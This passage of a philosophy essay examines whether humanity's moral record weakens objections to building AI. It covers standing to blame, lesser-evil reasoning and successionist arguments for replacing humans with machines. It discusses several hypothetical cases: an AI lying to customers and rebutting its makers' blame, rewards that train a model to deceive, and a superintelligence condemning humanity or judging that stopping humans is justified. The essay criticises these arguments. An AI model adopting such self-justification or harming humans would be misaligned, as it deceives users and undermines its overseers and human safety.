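Aikin also thinks that hypocrisy can be evidence that a standard is too demanding. If people regularly break a rule that they sincerely accept and have the means to follow, then perhaps nobody can reasonably be expected to follow it. For example, a critic might say that nobody may ever expose others to any risk of death without their consent, yet drive to work, as do most people who agree with her. It is more plausible that the rule is too strict than that every careful driver acts wrongly. This defeats the objection that creating AI breaks her rule, but it gives no reason to reject a narrower rule against taking a 1% risk of killing everyone, because nearly everyone follows that rule without effort.

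Sometimes a critic's failure to follow their own advice supports the criticism, which Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". A father who tells his son that cigarettes are addictive, but can't stop smoking, is good evidence for his own claim. Similarly, someone who can no longer write a report without AI is evidence for their own warning that offices are becoming dependent on it. Aikin adds that a person isn't a hypocrite for failing to act alone on a plan that requires cooperation. A train passenger who says everyone should rush an armed robber can stay in her seat until the others move without contradicting herself. So a laboratory that keeps training models while calling for a general pause has not shown that a pause would be unworkable. Whether people with bad records may complain about AI is a separate question.

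### What consistency demands

In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) describes the traditional view that tu quoque replies are legitimate requests for coherence but not good arguments. For example, if a woman condemns the creation of a risky AI but eats factory-farmed chicken, a defender of the AI may fairly ask how her views fit together.

She has three consistent answers. She can condemn both practices and stop buying the chicken, excuse both, or name a relevant difference, for instance that a country could close its farms next year but nobody could reverse human extinction. If she names a difference, she still has to explain why the suffering of chickens matters too little to make farming wrong. Consistency rules out treating like cases differently, but it doesn't determine which of her opinions she should change.

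The defender needs both factory farming and creating AI to be excusable, but the bad-record argument starts by calling humanity's record terrible. If factory farming is permissible, it doesn't belong on the list of wrongs. If it is wrong, and creating AI is like it in every relevant respect, then creating AI is wrong too. An act can be no worse than a wrong and still be equally wrong, so a defender who wants to show that creating AI is permissible must compare it with something permissible. Selling cars might do, but then the argument no longer relies on humanity's bad record.

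Society's tolerance of some of these wrongs doesn't show that it has excused them. People tolerate wrongs for many reasons, including that stopping them would be difficult or harmful. Most countries don't punish adultery, but this doesn't commit their citizens to thinking it is permissible. A government that can't persuade its neighbour to close a prison camp has tolerated the camp without approving of it.

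### Choosing the baseline

Comparisons can help justify an act when all the options are bad. Suppose a river is about to burst a dam, and the operator opens a gate that floods a farm but saves a town. Flooding the farm would normally be wrong, but here it is the lesser evil. She would lose this justification if she could have sent the water over empty land. She also can't defend herself by saying that a flood in 1953 destroyed ten farms, though that flood might still be useful as evidence of how fast the river rises.

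A lesser-evil defence of AI has the same structure. The relevant baseline is the future without AI, because nobody can choose a different past. Call the harm that humans have already done *R*, the future harm if people create AI *a*, and the future harm if they don't *b*. The total is *R* + *a* with AI and *R* + *b* without it, so *R* cancels out and creating AI changes the total by *a* − *b*. If historians discovered another massacre, AI's share of the total would shrink, but the choice would stay the same unless the discovery also changed our predictions of future harm.

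Past wrongs can still create duties. A state that stole land may have to return it, and people who have suffered terribly may have a stronger claim to assistance than people who have not. These duties could support an AI project that helped the victims, but they don't support a project merely because its makers belong to the species that harmed them.

The future without AI is also only one alternative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people can choose between three policies for the coming century.

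| Policy | Extinction risk from AI | Extinction risk from everything else | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build no powerful AI | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Build it quickly | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Build it slowly, with more testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |

On these figures, building AI quickly is better than never building it, perhaps because AI helps to prevent pandemics and wars, but it is not the lesser evil if building slowly is possible. An option counts only if somebody could choose it. A government might be able to slow the whole industry down, while a single company might not, so the two may face different baselines. Even the option with the lowest total harm may not be permissible. Many philosophers think a person may harm someone as the lesser evil only to prevent a much greater harm, and some of them would forbid it even then, as when a surgeon kills one patient to save five.

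Humanity's record belongs in the third column, as evidence about what people would do without AI. Someone who expects wars to continue at the 2025 rate will put a higher figure there than someone who expects peace. But the total of past wrongs is a poor guide, because it gives past practices the same weight whether or not they are likely to return. The Atlantic slave trade is a large part of the record but little evidence about the next fifty years, since it ended long ago and no government is proposing to bring it back. Factory farming is much better evidence, because it continues today and the farmers, supermarkets and shoppers who sustain it still have the same reasons to do so. But its likely continuation supports creating AI only if AI would reduce the suffering, and an AI that helped farmers raise more chickens in the same shed would increase it.

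## Whether people with a bad record may object to AI

A woman who eats factory-farmed chicken but condemns the creation of machines that suffer may have to change one of her opinions. According to the version of the bad-record argument based on moral standing, she has also lost the right to complain about AI, and so has everyone else, because they all belong to the species that built the farms.

Philosophers call the right to make a moral criticism "standing to blame". G. A. Cohen discussed it in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which starts from a 2003 BBC radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen thought this condemnation of Palestinian terrorism was out of place coming from Israel. He was objecting to the speaker, so he did not have to deny that the attacks were wrong.

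Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes Cohen's list of ways to answer an accusation. A company accused of releasing a dangerous model can deny that it released the model, or say that it had a good justification or excuse. It can also challenge the accuser's right to make the charge, without disputing the charge itself. Cohen describes two ways of doing this. "Look who's talking" means that the critic has done something similar or worse. "You're involved in it yourself" means that the critic helped to bring about what she condemns, perhaps by ordering it or supplying the means. Even if a soldier should have refused a Nazi officer's order, the officer can't condemn him for obeying it, though Cohen adds that everyone else still can.

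A later reply to Cohen, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that his condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and motivated by anger, so he had no standing to voice it. In disputes about standing, each side can easily keep questioning the other's right to speak while nobody discusses the original charge.

### Why hypocrisy might silence a critic

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks that hypocritical blame violates the equal standing of persons. Disapproval is unpleasant, and people who behave well have a claim to be spared it. Suppose a man regularly lies to his sister but resents her for lying to him. He thinks she has lost her claim to be spared disapproval by lying, yet he keeps his own, as if his interests mattered more than hers. On Wallace's account, blaming her commits him to examining his own conduct just as critically, and he may still resent her lie if he faces up to his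 own lies.

Todd objects that hypocritical indignation is wrong even if nobody hears it or its target doesn't exist. A bully who fumes at King Joffrey, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, is a hypocrite, but nobody can owe anything to a fictional character. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* defends accounts like Wallace's against this objection.

Todd's own explanation is that hypocrites aren't committed to the value they invoke. He takes commitment to require at least believing that the value is genuine and having some motivation to act on it. He imagines three shopkeepers who are furious about a shoplifter. The first steals from other shops. The second has tried to, but his car broke down or the shop was closed. The third would like to steal but has no car. Todd thinks all three lack standing, because only luck separates the second and third from the first.

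On this account, a clean record isn't enough to entitle someone to condemn others. An AI company that has never trained a dangerous model may be in no position to condemn the market leader for training one if the company would have done the same with more computing power.

Someone can also take part in a wrong without losing the standing to blame others for it. Todd imagines Jonas, a death-camp commander who secretly opposes the Nazis and stays in his post to save prisoners. To keep up appearances, he has to send someone to check the fence for escapees, and he picks the guard he thinks most likely to let them go. The guard sounds the alarm, and the prisoners die. Jonas gave the order, yet it seems appropriate for him to blame the guard.

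The same reasoning applies to people who have worked on AI. A researcher who helped train a model and then resigned because she thought the next one was too dangerous is involved in what she condemns, but her resignation is some evidence that she cares about the danger. A director who told her to skip the safety tests and now blames her for skipping them is much more like the typical Nazi commander in Cohen's example.

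People can also regain the standing to blame others. Todd discusses Paul, who left his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world and at 45 is a devoted husband and father. Todd thinks Paul may blame another young man who does the same, although Paul can't claim to be baffled that anyone could behave like that. A woman who gave up factory-farmed meat last year may likewise condemn the creation of machines that suffer.

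Lippert-Rasmussen rejects Todd's account in *Does Lack of Commitment Undermine the Hypocrite's Standing to Blame?*, arguing that a lack of commitment is the wrong kind of thing to explain why hypocrites lose standing. The paper proposes an account based on comparative fairness instead.

Others doubt that standing exists at all. The philosopher Macalester Bell objects that people with plenty of moral faults other than hypocrisy may still blame wrongdoers. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, who believe in standing, accept that they have to explain what makes hypocrisy special. Matt King argues in *Attending to Blame* (2020) that the problem with hypocritical blamers is that they pay attention to the wrong things. A sceptic could also say that a hypocrite's only fault is failing to blame himself. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who never answers emails on time and never feels bad about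 it. That is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains about someone else's late reply.

The sceptics seem right that a hypocrite may be telling the truth and that other people can learn from what the hypocrite says, while Todd seems right that the colleague's complaint is an extra offence. We don't have to choose between them to assess the argument about AI. The standing version fails if the sceptics are right, and if they are wrong, its defenders still have to show that people have lost their standing and that losing it matters.

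### What a critic can lose

A critic's hypocrisy does not affect whether her charge is true. If a convicted arsonist shouts that a hotel is on fire, his record may make the guests suspicious, but they should still leave, because his record has no bearing on whether there is a fire.

Someone's record can affect how much we should trust their word. Todd gives the example of a film critic who raves about a film that later proves to be a disaster. People then doubt her taste, even after she admits the mistake. Someone who spent years defending reckless AI releases may deserve the same doubts when he calls a release safe or unsafe. We then have to check his reasons, and often we can. For example, if he says a model helped testers break into a hospital's network, another team can repeat the test.

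Standing also concerns blame, and many objections to AI don't blame anybody. Todd uses "blame" to mean a reaction such as indignation, which goes beyond judging that somebody is blameworthy. A nurse who reports that a chatbot recommends the wrong dose for infants is giving the company information, and a voter who wants a limit on the size of training runs is making a demand about the future. Neither has to feel indignant, so both could still speak up even if they had lost all standing to blame.

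Hypocrisy undermines a person's blame of AI companies only if it concerns the same value as the blame. Someone who buys the cheapest chicken and doesn't care how it lived may have no standing to be outraged about the suffering of machines. But if she is outraged that a company would take a 1% risk of killing everyone, she is appealing to a different value. She is a hypocrite about that only if she would take a similar risk herself, and few people would.

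A defender might say nobody may blame the developers, because anyone in their position would have done the same. Todd points out that this can mean two things. It may be a claim about the critic's actual values, which accuses the critic of hypocrisy and needs evidence about that critic. Or it may mean that the situation would have pushed anyone into it, which is a reason to think the developers are less culpable. Todd finds it hard to see how someone could be fully blameworthy if nobody may blame him because anyone would have done the same. The defender's premise is also doubtful, since some people in the developers' position have resigned.

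The charge of hypocrisy is even less plausible against people who had little part in humanity's wrongs. It would be grotesque to tell a woman held in a forced marriage that she can't complain about AI because humans enslave each other. She didn't choose the practice and has good reason to hate it. Humanity also has no procedure for making decisions together, so it is hard to see how anyone else could have forfeited her right to complain.

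Neither Wallace's account nor Todd's supports the Delo column's further view that humans no longer deserve protection. On Wallace's account, wrongdoers lose only their protection from disapproval. A thief may still jump out of the way of a speeding car, and his neighbours may still ask the police to stop the driver. If a drug company offers him a place in a risky trial, he can refuse without first proving that he has led a good life.

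People can forfeit some of their protection by attacking others. If a man is strangling someone, a passer-by may use force to pull him off, and the attacker has no right to fight back. But he has lost his protection only against the force needed to stop the attack. An animal activist might argue that the owners of factory farms are in a similar position. Even if she is right, that would justify at most interfering with the farms, not creating a machine that might kill the owners, their children and the animals.

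About a quarter of the people alive are under 15, and the youngest have no moral record. Babies can't object to AI themselves, so adults have to object for them. Those adults may be hypocrites, but that doesn't defeat the objection, because the claim belongs to the child. In the same way, a lawyer convicted of drunk driving can represent a child injured by a drunk driver. Future people also have their own claims, which no one alive today can give up for them. Animals have an even stronger case, since they are among the main victims of humanity's record. Dismissing an objection made for them on the grounds that humans already harm them would treat that harm as a reason to risk more.

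Governments with bad records can lose standing too. Todd mentions a debate among legal philosophers about whether a state may hold people responsible for crimes it was complicit in. The same problem would arise if a government pressed a laboratory to rush a model into military use and then prosecuted the laboratory for cutting corners. But the government could still require inspections and withdraw the model, because its authority to do so doesn't depend on its own record.

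Questioning a critic's standing can still be useful, but only if the conversation continues afterwards. Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that such challenges help people reach a shared understanding of the supposed wrong. If someone asks the woman who eats chicken why machine suffering bothers her more, she may discover that she really dislikes a company creating a mind in order to sell it, which is a different and perhaps better objection.

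### When an AI answers back

An AI that could understand and respond to moral reasons might question its makers' standing to blame it. For example, a company might train an AI never to deceive anyone while its own salespeople mislead customers about what the AI can do. If the AI then lied to a customer and the company's managers were indignant, it could fairly reply that the company deceives customers too.

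On both Wallace's account and Todd's, the AI could fairly object to being blamed by the managers, at least until they admitted that their own conduct was just as bad. But the customer could still blame the AI, and the rule against lying would still apply to it. The company could also retrain the AI without blaming it. The managers' hypocrisy doesn't settle whether the company may alter a mind that objects, because that depends on what duties are owed to created minds.

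The AI might add that its developer made it lie, for instance by rewarding it during training whenever customers liked its answers. Todd holds that replies of this kind work in one of two ways. If the training left the AI unable to do anything else, the AI isn't responsible and nobody should blame it. If it could have told the truth, the rewards are evidence that the developer didn't care much about honesty, so the developer is badly placed to complain, though the customer isn't. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, King discusses a more extreme case, in which a hidden designer has planned an agent's actions in the finest detail. Developers have much less control than that over what a language model writes, although they choose the rewards.

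Safety researchers sometimes deliberately give an AI a chance to misbehave. In a similar example from King, Charlie knows that his friend Linus is trying to avoid sweets, but takes him to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop and then scolds him for ordering a scoop. King thinks Charlie's part in tempting Linus weakens his right to complain, even if he did nothing wrong. Todd thinks Charlie seems out of line only because his choice of restaurant suggests that he doesn't care about Linus's diet. If Todd is right, researchers who tempt an AI to lie because they want to prevent lies keep their standing to blame it, much as Jonas did. If King is right, they may have to leave the blaming to somebody else, though they can still report the result.

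The AI's complaint would also be weaker if the two standards differed for a good reason. An employee who falsely tells a friend that a haircut looks nice misleads one person, but a system that talks to millions of people could mislead all of them in the same way. It may therefore be reasonable to hold the system to a stricter standard than the people who made it.

### How an AI might judge humanity

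The AI could also go beyond defending itself and condemn humanity's whole record. Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town considers this possibility in the July 2026 paper *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He asks readers to imagine that alien spaceships will reach Earth in 2040 after intercepting all our broadcasts, and to consider whether humans would try to become better before they arrived.

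Van Belle then proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. He writes that he has no empirical evidence for them, and that his confidence ratings are subjective and mostly meant to invite further discussion.

| Principle | What it would mean | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | The AI treats lesser beings as it hopes its own superior successor will treat it | High |
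| Increasing morality | More conscious beings are more compassionate and fair | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | More conscious beings draw finer moral distinctions | High |
| Increasing variance | AIs differ morally more than humans do, so the worst could be worse than any human | High |
| Insurance | The AI preserves other species in case something valuable disappears with them | High |
| Precaution | The AI protects beings that might be sentient | High |
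| Family preference | The AI favours its makers, as children may favour their parents | Low |
| Gradualism | The AI gives less sentient species fewer rights and resources | High |

Even if all eight were true, we could not infer from them how the AI would treat people, because some of them conflict. Under precaution it would protect humans, and under gradualism it would put its own needs first. British law recognises lobsters as sentient, but people in Britain still eat them. "Recurprocity" depends on the AI expecting a successor that will know and care how it behaved. An AI confident that it could prevent any successor would not have this reason to be kind.

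Van Belle also drafts a scorecard of humans' efforts to create sentient superintelligence. Humans get their highest mark for financial investment, and negative marks for the quality of their data, their philosophical reflection and the purposes of their AI systems. He says a fuller scorecard would cover how humans treat one another, other species and the environment. A company that spent recklessly to be first would score well on investment, because that mark measures people's usefulness to the judge rather than their moral goodness.

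If a superintelligence condemned humanity, its verdict would be good evidence that we deserved it only if the superintelligence knew the facts and had sound values. If it had picked up the verdict from the more pessimistic parts of its training data, the verdict would add little to what people had already written.

An AI might also lack the standing to blame us. Todd has since proposed a "be better" norm, roughly that people should criticise others only where they do better themselves. He starts from ordinary retorts, such as when a classmate mocks a teenager's drawing of a dragon and she tells him to do better. An AI that has never owned a farm or governed a country has a clean record, but it has had no opportunity to commit the wrongs we committed in those roles, like the shopkeeper who never stole because he had no car. To show that it does better than us, the AI would need to have had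 power over weaker beings and treated them well.

Even if the AI's verdict on humanity were true and it had excellent standing to judge, it would not be entitled to punish everyone. If it judged individuals separately from their species, as Van Belle expects, it would find no fault in a newborn baby and little in most adults that would justify killing them.

The verdict would also not help the people who want to build the AI. If they expect a fair judge to condemn humans for recklessness and cruelty, they should expect it to condemn a reckless AI project too. Van Belle himself concludes that people should behave better, individually and collectively, and take more care over the goals, data and methods they use to develop AI.

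## The case for replacing humans with morally better machines

Eric Dietrich doubts that humans can improve as much as Van Belle hopes. Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, sets out the reasoning behind his view that they should build better machines and then die out. In steps:

1. People have a duty to become more moral.
2. Evolution limits how moral they can become.
3. Machines without that evolutionary past could be far more moral, and could preserve what is valuable about humans, such as art and science.
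4. So people should build those machines.
5. Once the machines exist, humans will be pointless at best and harmful at worst, so they should bring about their own extinction.

### The duty to improve

Dietrich's example of moral growth is a child who enjoys pulling the wings off flies and becomes an adult who finds it cruel. The child first learns that others have their own fears, hopes and pains. She then takes a harder step, which Dietrich calls the Copernican turn, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. She sees that others are like her and that she matters, and concludes that they matter too. Dietrich thinks she also has to feel sympathy, because reasoning alone is not enough.

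He says nobody has a duty to get better at mathematics or music. But people do horrible things to one another and to animals every day, and they would have to become more moral to stop.

That duty seems real, but it's odd to think a replacement could fulfil it. A man who ought to stop lying to his wife can't do his duty by finding her a more honest husband. Dietrich could answer that the duty is meant to reduce harm, and that the wife would be better off. But then we have to compare replacing humanity with other ways of reducing harm. Closing factory farms would prevent an enormous amount of suffering without requiring human extinction.

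### Evolution and its limits

Dietrich blames much human wrongdoing on preferences for kin, for one's own group and for mating, which helped our ancestors to reproduce. He says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse, and compares this with langur monkeys, among which a male who takes over a troop kills his predecessor's infants. He traces racism to competition between groups. He also argues that rape must be either an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations for mating, because most victims are young women and most offenders are young men.

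All three explanations are open to dispute. Adoptive parents are no more closely related to their children than stepfathers are, yet a 2009 Dutch study by Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues found a higher risk of maltreatment in stepfamilies but not in adoptive families. Agencies screen adoptive parents, which may explain the difference, but that would mean social arrangements can overcome any evolved tendency. The age of rapists is weak evidence of an adaptation for mating, because young men also commit most robberies. Many rape victims are also children, older women or men. Calling rape a by-product of evolution explains even less, since piano playing is also a by-product of hands and brains that evolved for other purposes, and whole societies have done without it.

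Even if these preferences evolved, how much harm they cause varies with circumstances. Dietrich grants that historical accident determines which groups people hate. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency. Historians estimate that murder was at least ten times as common in medieval England as it is today. These populations' genes can hardly have changed enough to explain such shifts. Dietrich himself describes how whole nations very slowly came to see slavery as wrong.

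He also limits his evolutionary explanation to statistically common wrongs, such as lying, assault and child abuse. He sets aside people such as Hitler and Pol Pot, whose evil he vaguely attributes to broken minds and rare circumstances. This leaves some of the worst parts of humanity's record unexplained, and Pol Pot could not have emptied Cambodia's cities without thousands of ordinary followers.

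There may well be a limit to how moral humans can become, since few people will ever care about strangers as much as about their own children. But Dietrich's argument works only if people are already close to that limit. In a companion essay, he dismisses moral education as either futile or possible only through draconian measures, then invites anyone who disagrees to try it, since there is nothing to lose. If so, it would make sense to try moral education before resorting to extinction.

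### Whether the machines would be moral

Sympathy is a feeling, so Dietrich's machines would have to be conscious. He admits that nobody knows what produces consciousness, but he argues that consciousness comes with intelligence. He reasons that humans are machines made of meat and are both intelligent and conscious, so a machine with human-level intelligence is virtually certain to be conscious too. He thinks even a robot cockroach would almost certainly be conscious.

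Inferring from humans that intelligent machines must be conscious is like studying birds and concluding that anything that flies must have feathers. Humans also have living cells and a metabolism, and consciousness might depend on those. If Dietrich is wrong, his plan would be a disaster by his own standards, because humans would have left the planet to machines that felt nothing and so, on his account, could not be moral.

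Dietrich accepts that concern for others doesn't follow from intelligence, since many clever people are evil. He thinks it follows from the Copernican turn, which his machines would complete at once. But the turn starts from the thought that oneself matters, which humans have because they evolved to feel hunger and fear. A machine that didn't evolve might not matter to itself, and would then have no self-concern to extend to others. Its designers could give it some, but then its interests might conflict with ours.

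Evolution also produced much of human kindness, as Dietrich recognises when he says that people are hardwired to be moral as well as immoral. Lacking an evolutionary past is therefore not enough to make a machine good.

Dietrich infers from the machines' moral superiority that they wouldn't kill us. But in his companion essay, he says only that harming another being is "normally" wrong, because even a society of machines would have to deal with its bad members. The same essay compares humans to asteroids because humans are causing a mass extinction. A machine that believed both claims might consider stopping humans a justified exception. It would also share Dietrich's view that the best future has no humans in it. Perhaps it would try to persuade us to leave instead of killing us, but that doesn't follow from its being more moral than we are.

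Dietrich expected engineers to discover the algorithms of the human mind and remove at least some of the parts responsible for abominable behaviour. Developers now train language models on human writing, then use further training to discourage bad behaviour. The writing contains lies, threats and racial hatred as well as arguments against them, so the models indirectly acquire some of the tendencies we inherited from evolution. Judging how well the further training works requires evidence about the models' behaviour.

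Something like evolution could also begin again among the machines, because companies keep and copy the models that customers like. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that, without moderation, the AI personas that spread are those that get resources from people by claiming to be conscious, forming emotional bonds or arousing protective instincts. Those traits help a persona spread whether or not it cares about anyone.

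Dietrich answers a different objection, which he calls Weinberg's Problem after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. The objection is that the machines would inherit a scientific view of the world without ever having believed that thunder was a god's hammer, so they might feel no awe and have no urge to create art or explore. Dietrich replies that philosophy would prevent this, because the machines would be as puzzled as we are by consciousness and free will, and puzzlement can turn into wonder. He may be right, but a capacity for wonder gives us little reason to replace humans with these machines, since it would also make them interesting company for humans.

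### Shiller's argument from welfare

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on human guilt. Shiller argues that human lives are much worse than they could be, and that artificial creatures could have better ones. His Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

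He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to avoid giving these minds our defects, among which he counts cruelty, joint pain, ageing and desires that nobody could satisfy. Even a morally perfect species would have to consider his argument if it had the other defects, so the argument depends little on humanity's moral record.

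Shiller then adds the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause deals with a well-known puzzle. Suppose a government uses up its oil and water to make the present generation richer. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in the country two centuries later would never have existed without it. They suffer from drought, but they therefore can't say that the policy made them worse off.

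Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller takes this as support for the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids improving our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, whoever they turn out to be. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. If different people would exist depending on what we choose, our choice makes nobody's life better or worse, and we are only choosing between a future with more well-being and one with less. It would then be arbitrary to have a reason to avoid the worse future but none to choose the better one.

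He also argues that most large policies do some good and some harm in the distant future. If only the harms counted, we could hardly adopt any policy, so the benefits must count too.

But a benefit can make an act permissible without making it a duty. The lives a new hospital will save may justify the noise of building it, yet a town with adequate healthcare may do nothing wrong by not building one. Benefits to future beings could similarly offset harms to them without giving us a strong reason to create the happiest beings possible. Shiller's symmetry is more plausible for a consequentialist.

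Shiller's conclusion is more modest than the word "extinction" suggests. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, and he leaves open whether it is an obligation. He would not stop anyone from having children or force the change on people who don't want it, and he isn't asking anyone to kill themselves. Humans could die out gradually by having fewer children in each generation, and the last of them would have their artificial descendants for company.

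Under those conditions, humans probably wouldn't die out. If 99% of people chose to have only artificial children, the other 1% would still number about 82 million, more than enough to keep the species going. Shiller's proposal would then produce a smaller human population living beside a large artificial one, unless somebody broke his rule against force.

Shiller considers three objections. One is that imperfection gives life depth, since achievements mean more when failure is possible. He agrees, but doubts that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. No one teaches a child to be bad with money so that being solvent will mean more later. If some limitations, such as a tendency to pursue hopeless romances, were good for artificial creatures, designers could include them.

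Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. This is a prediction about engineering and could be wrong. The reply also matters less to people who care about their own descendants than to someone who only wants as much well-being as possible. A father whose daughter is ill wants a treatment for her, even if adopting a healthy child would be easier.

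The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be more varied than humans and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, so his argument no longer requires extinction. He also says that a large artificial population would allow much of the Earth to return to its natural state. But in a footnote he describes a stronger thesis, that we should end all animal life as well because wild animals suffer so much, and he considers it about as plausible. Dietrich could not accept this stronger thesis, because he wants humans to go partly for the sake of other species.

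Shiller invites sceptics to read his argument as a reason to doubt its assumptions. They can deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one, which he calls a very reasonable stance. They can also say that humans have some irreplaceable value, or that we owe future generations very little. The doubt about whether we could know that a machine is conscious is especially serious, because people would have to settle it before the last humans died.

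### Successionism in the technology industry

These arguments have since moved from philosophy journals into the technology industry. *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* (The Indian Express) reports that Musk testified in 2026 that he once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Vox dates the accusation to 2015. The testimony is Musk's own account of a private conversation, given in support of his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost, but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original mission, so the verdict isn't evidence of whether he remembered the conversation with Page accurately.

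Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has expressed a similar view. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". In an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

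Most parents would be horrified by the button, but they would also try to stop a grown-up son who was attacking the neighbours. Having children doesn't oblige parents to let those children kill them. A person who begs a robber not to shoot usually isn't worried about his DNA, and people can likewise object to extinction without thinking that DNA is sacred.

In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox, the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss that we can't imagine, we should let it.

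One torch can light another without going out, so Faggella's image supports creating conscious machines, if they are possible, but supports ending humanity only if humans and machines can't coexist. The argument also depends on whether the machines that replace us are in fact conscious. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he would be content for humans to disappear, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But libraries also preserve human text, and few people would think a planet of libraries was a good substitute for a planet of people.

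Kulveit suggests why such views spread. Many people who build AI have heard that it could kill everyone, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of catastrophe or anxious to be on the winning side of history. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all this discomfort. Contempt for humans makes their replacement seem a smaller loss, and guilt about animals and the environment can make it seem fair. On this account, people may dwell on humanity's bad record partly because doing so makes them more comfortable with their own work.

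One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write a similar account of why people worry about AI safety. Kulveit says he is explaining why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. A comforting belief can be true, as when a patient hopes a lump is harmless and it is. But if a belief spreads because it comforts people, the number of engineers who hold it is poor evidence for it, and an engineer who suddenly finds it convincing has a reason to recheck the argument.

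### Favouring one's own kind

Page's alleged insult relies on an analogy with racism. Speciesists give less weight to beings of other species, as racists do to people of other races, so if racism is a prejudice, speciesism may be too. Shiller similarly suggests that attachment to our species resembles familiar biases in favour of our own sex or race.

Bernard Williams rejected the analogy with racism in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that humans are not especially important to the universe, because nothing is, but he thought that things matter because they matter to someone, and that humans matter to humans. He also saw a difference between "he's human" and "he's white" as reasons for helping someone. Racists who are challenged usually look for another justification, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas most people think being human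 is reason enough to be helped.

Williams imagined fair-minded, benevolent aliens who come to know us well and conclude that, because our prejudices can't be reformed, this part of the universe would be better off without us. He thought it would be reasonable to ask a human who sided with them, "Which side are you on?" The aliens' view is close to Dietrich's, and Williams's response doesn't depend on showing that humans are better than the aliens think.

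The philosopher Peter Singer has objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone with doubts about their own side. A slaveholder could have asked it of an abolitionist. Singer is right that loyalty can't justify everything we might do to outsiders, but the case against replacement doesn't need it to. A mother may give her own child the last place in a lifeboat, but she may not throw another child overboard to make room. Humans who decline to create their successors don't harm them, because the successors don't exist. Even a fairly weak right to favour one's own kind is therefore enough to justify refusing to be replaced, though it would not justify torturing or deleting conscious machines that already existed.

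Loyalty to humans also doesn't have to be about biology. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, bases partiality on how much of an agent's identity others carry, including its memories, values and relationships. The agent adds up everyone's well-being after multiplying each individual's well-being, *w*, by their connectedness to the agent, *c*:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

To calculate *c*, Hendrycks divides an identity into pieces of information. Individuals who have the same piece split the credit for it, so a private memory counts for more than knowing English.

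He applies this to communities as well as individuals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a community's identity consists of 100 equal parts and that a vast population of AIs has only five of them, all general knowledge. Suppose also that every human has a well-being of 6.

| Who exists | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Only AIs, each with a well-being of 10 | 0.05 × 10 | 0.5 |
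| Humans and AIs with a well-being of 10 | 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 | 6.2 |
| Humans and AIs with a well-being of 1 | 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 1 | 5.75 |

In the rows that include AIs, the AIs are so numerous that they get practically all the credit for the five shared pieces. Doubling their number would change nothing, because the same credit would be split twice as many ways. This blocks the argument that enough mildly contented machines would be worth more than humanity. Hendrycks also allows for AIs that gradually become part of a community through shared history, so he isn't defending a world for humans alone.

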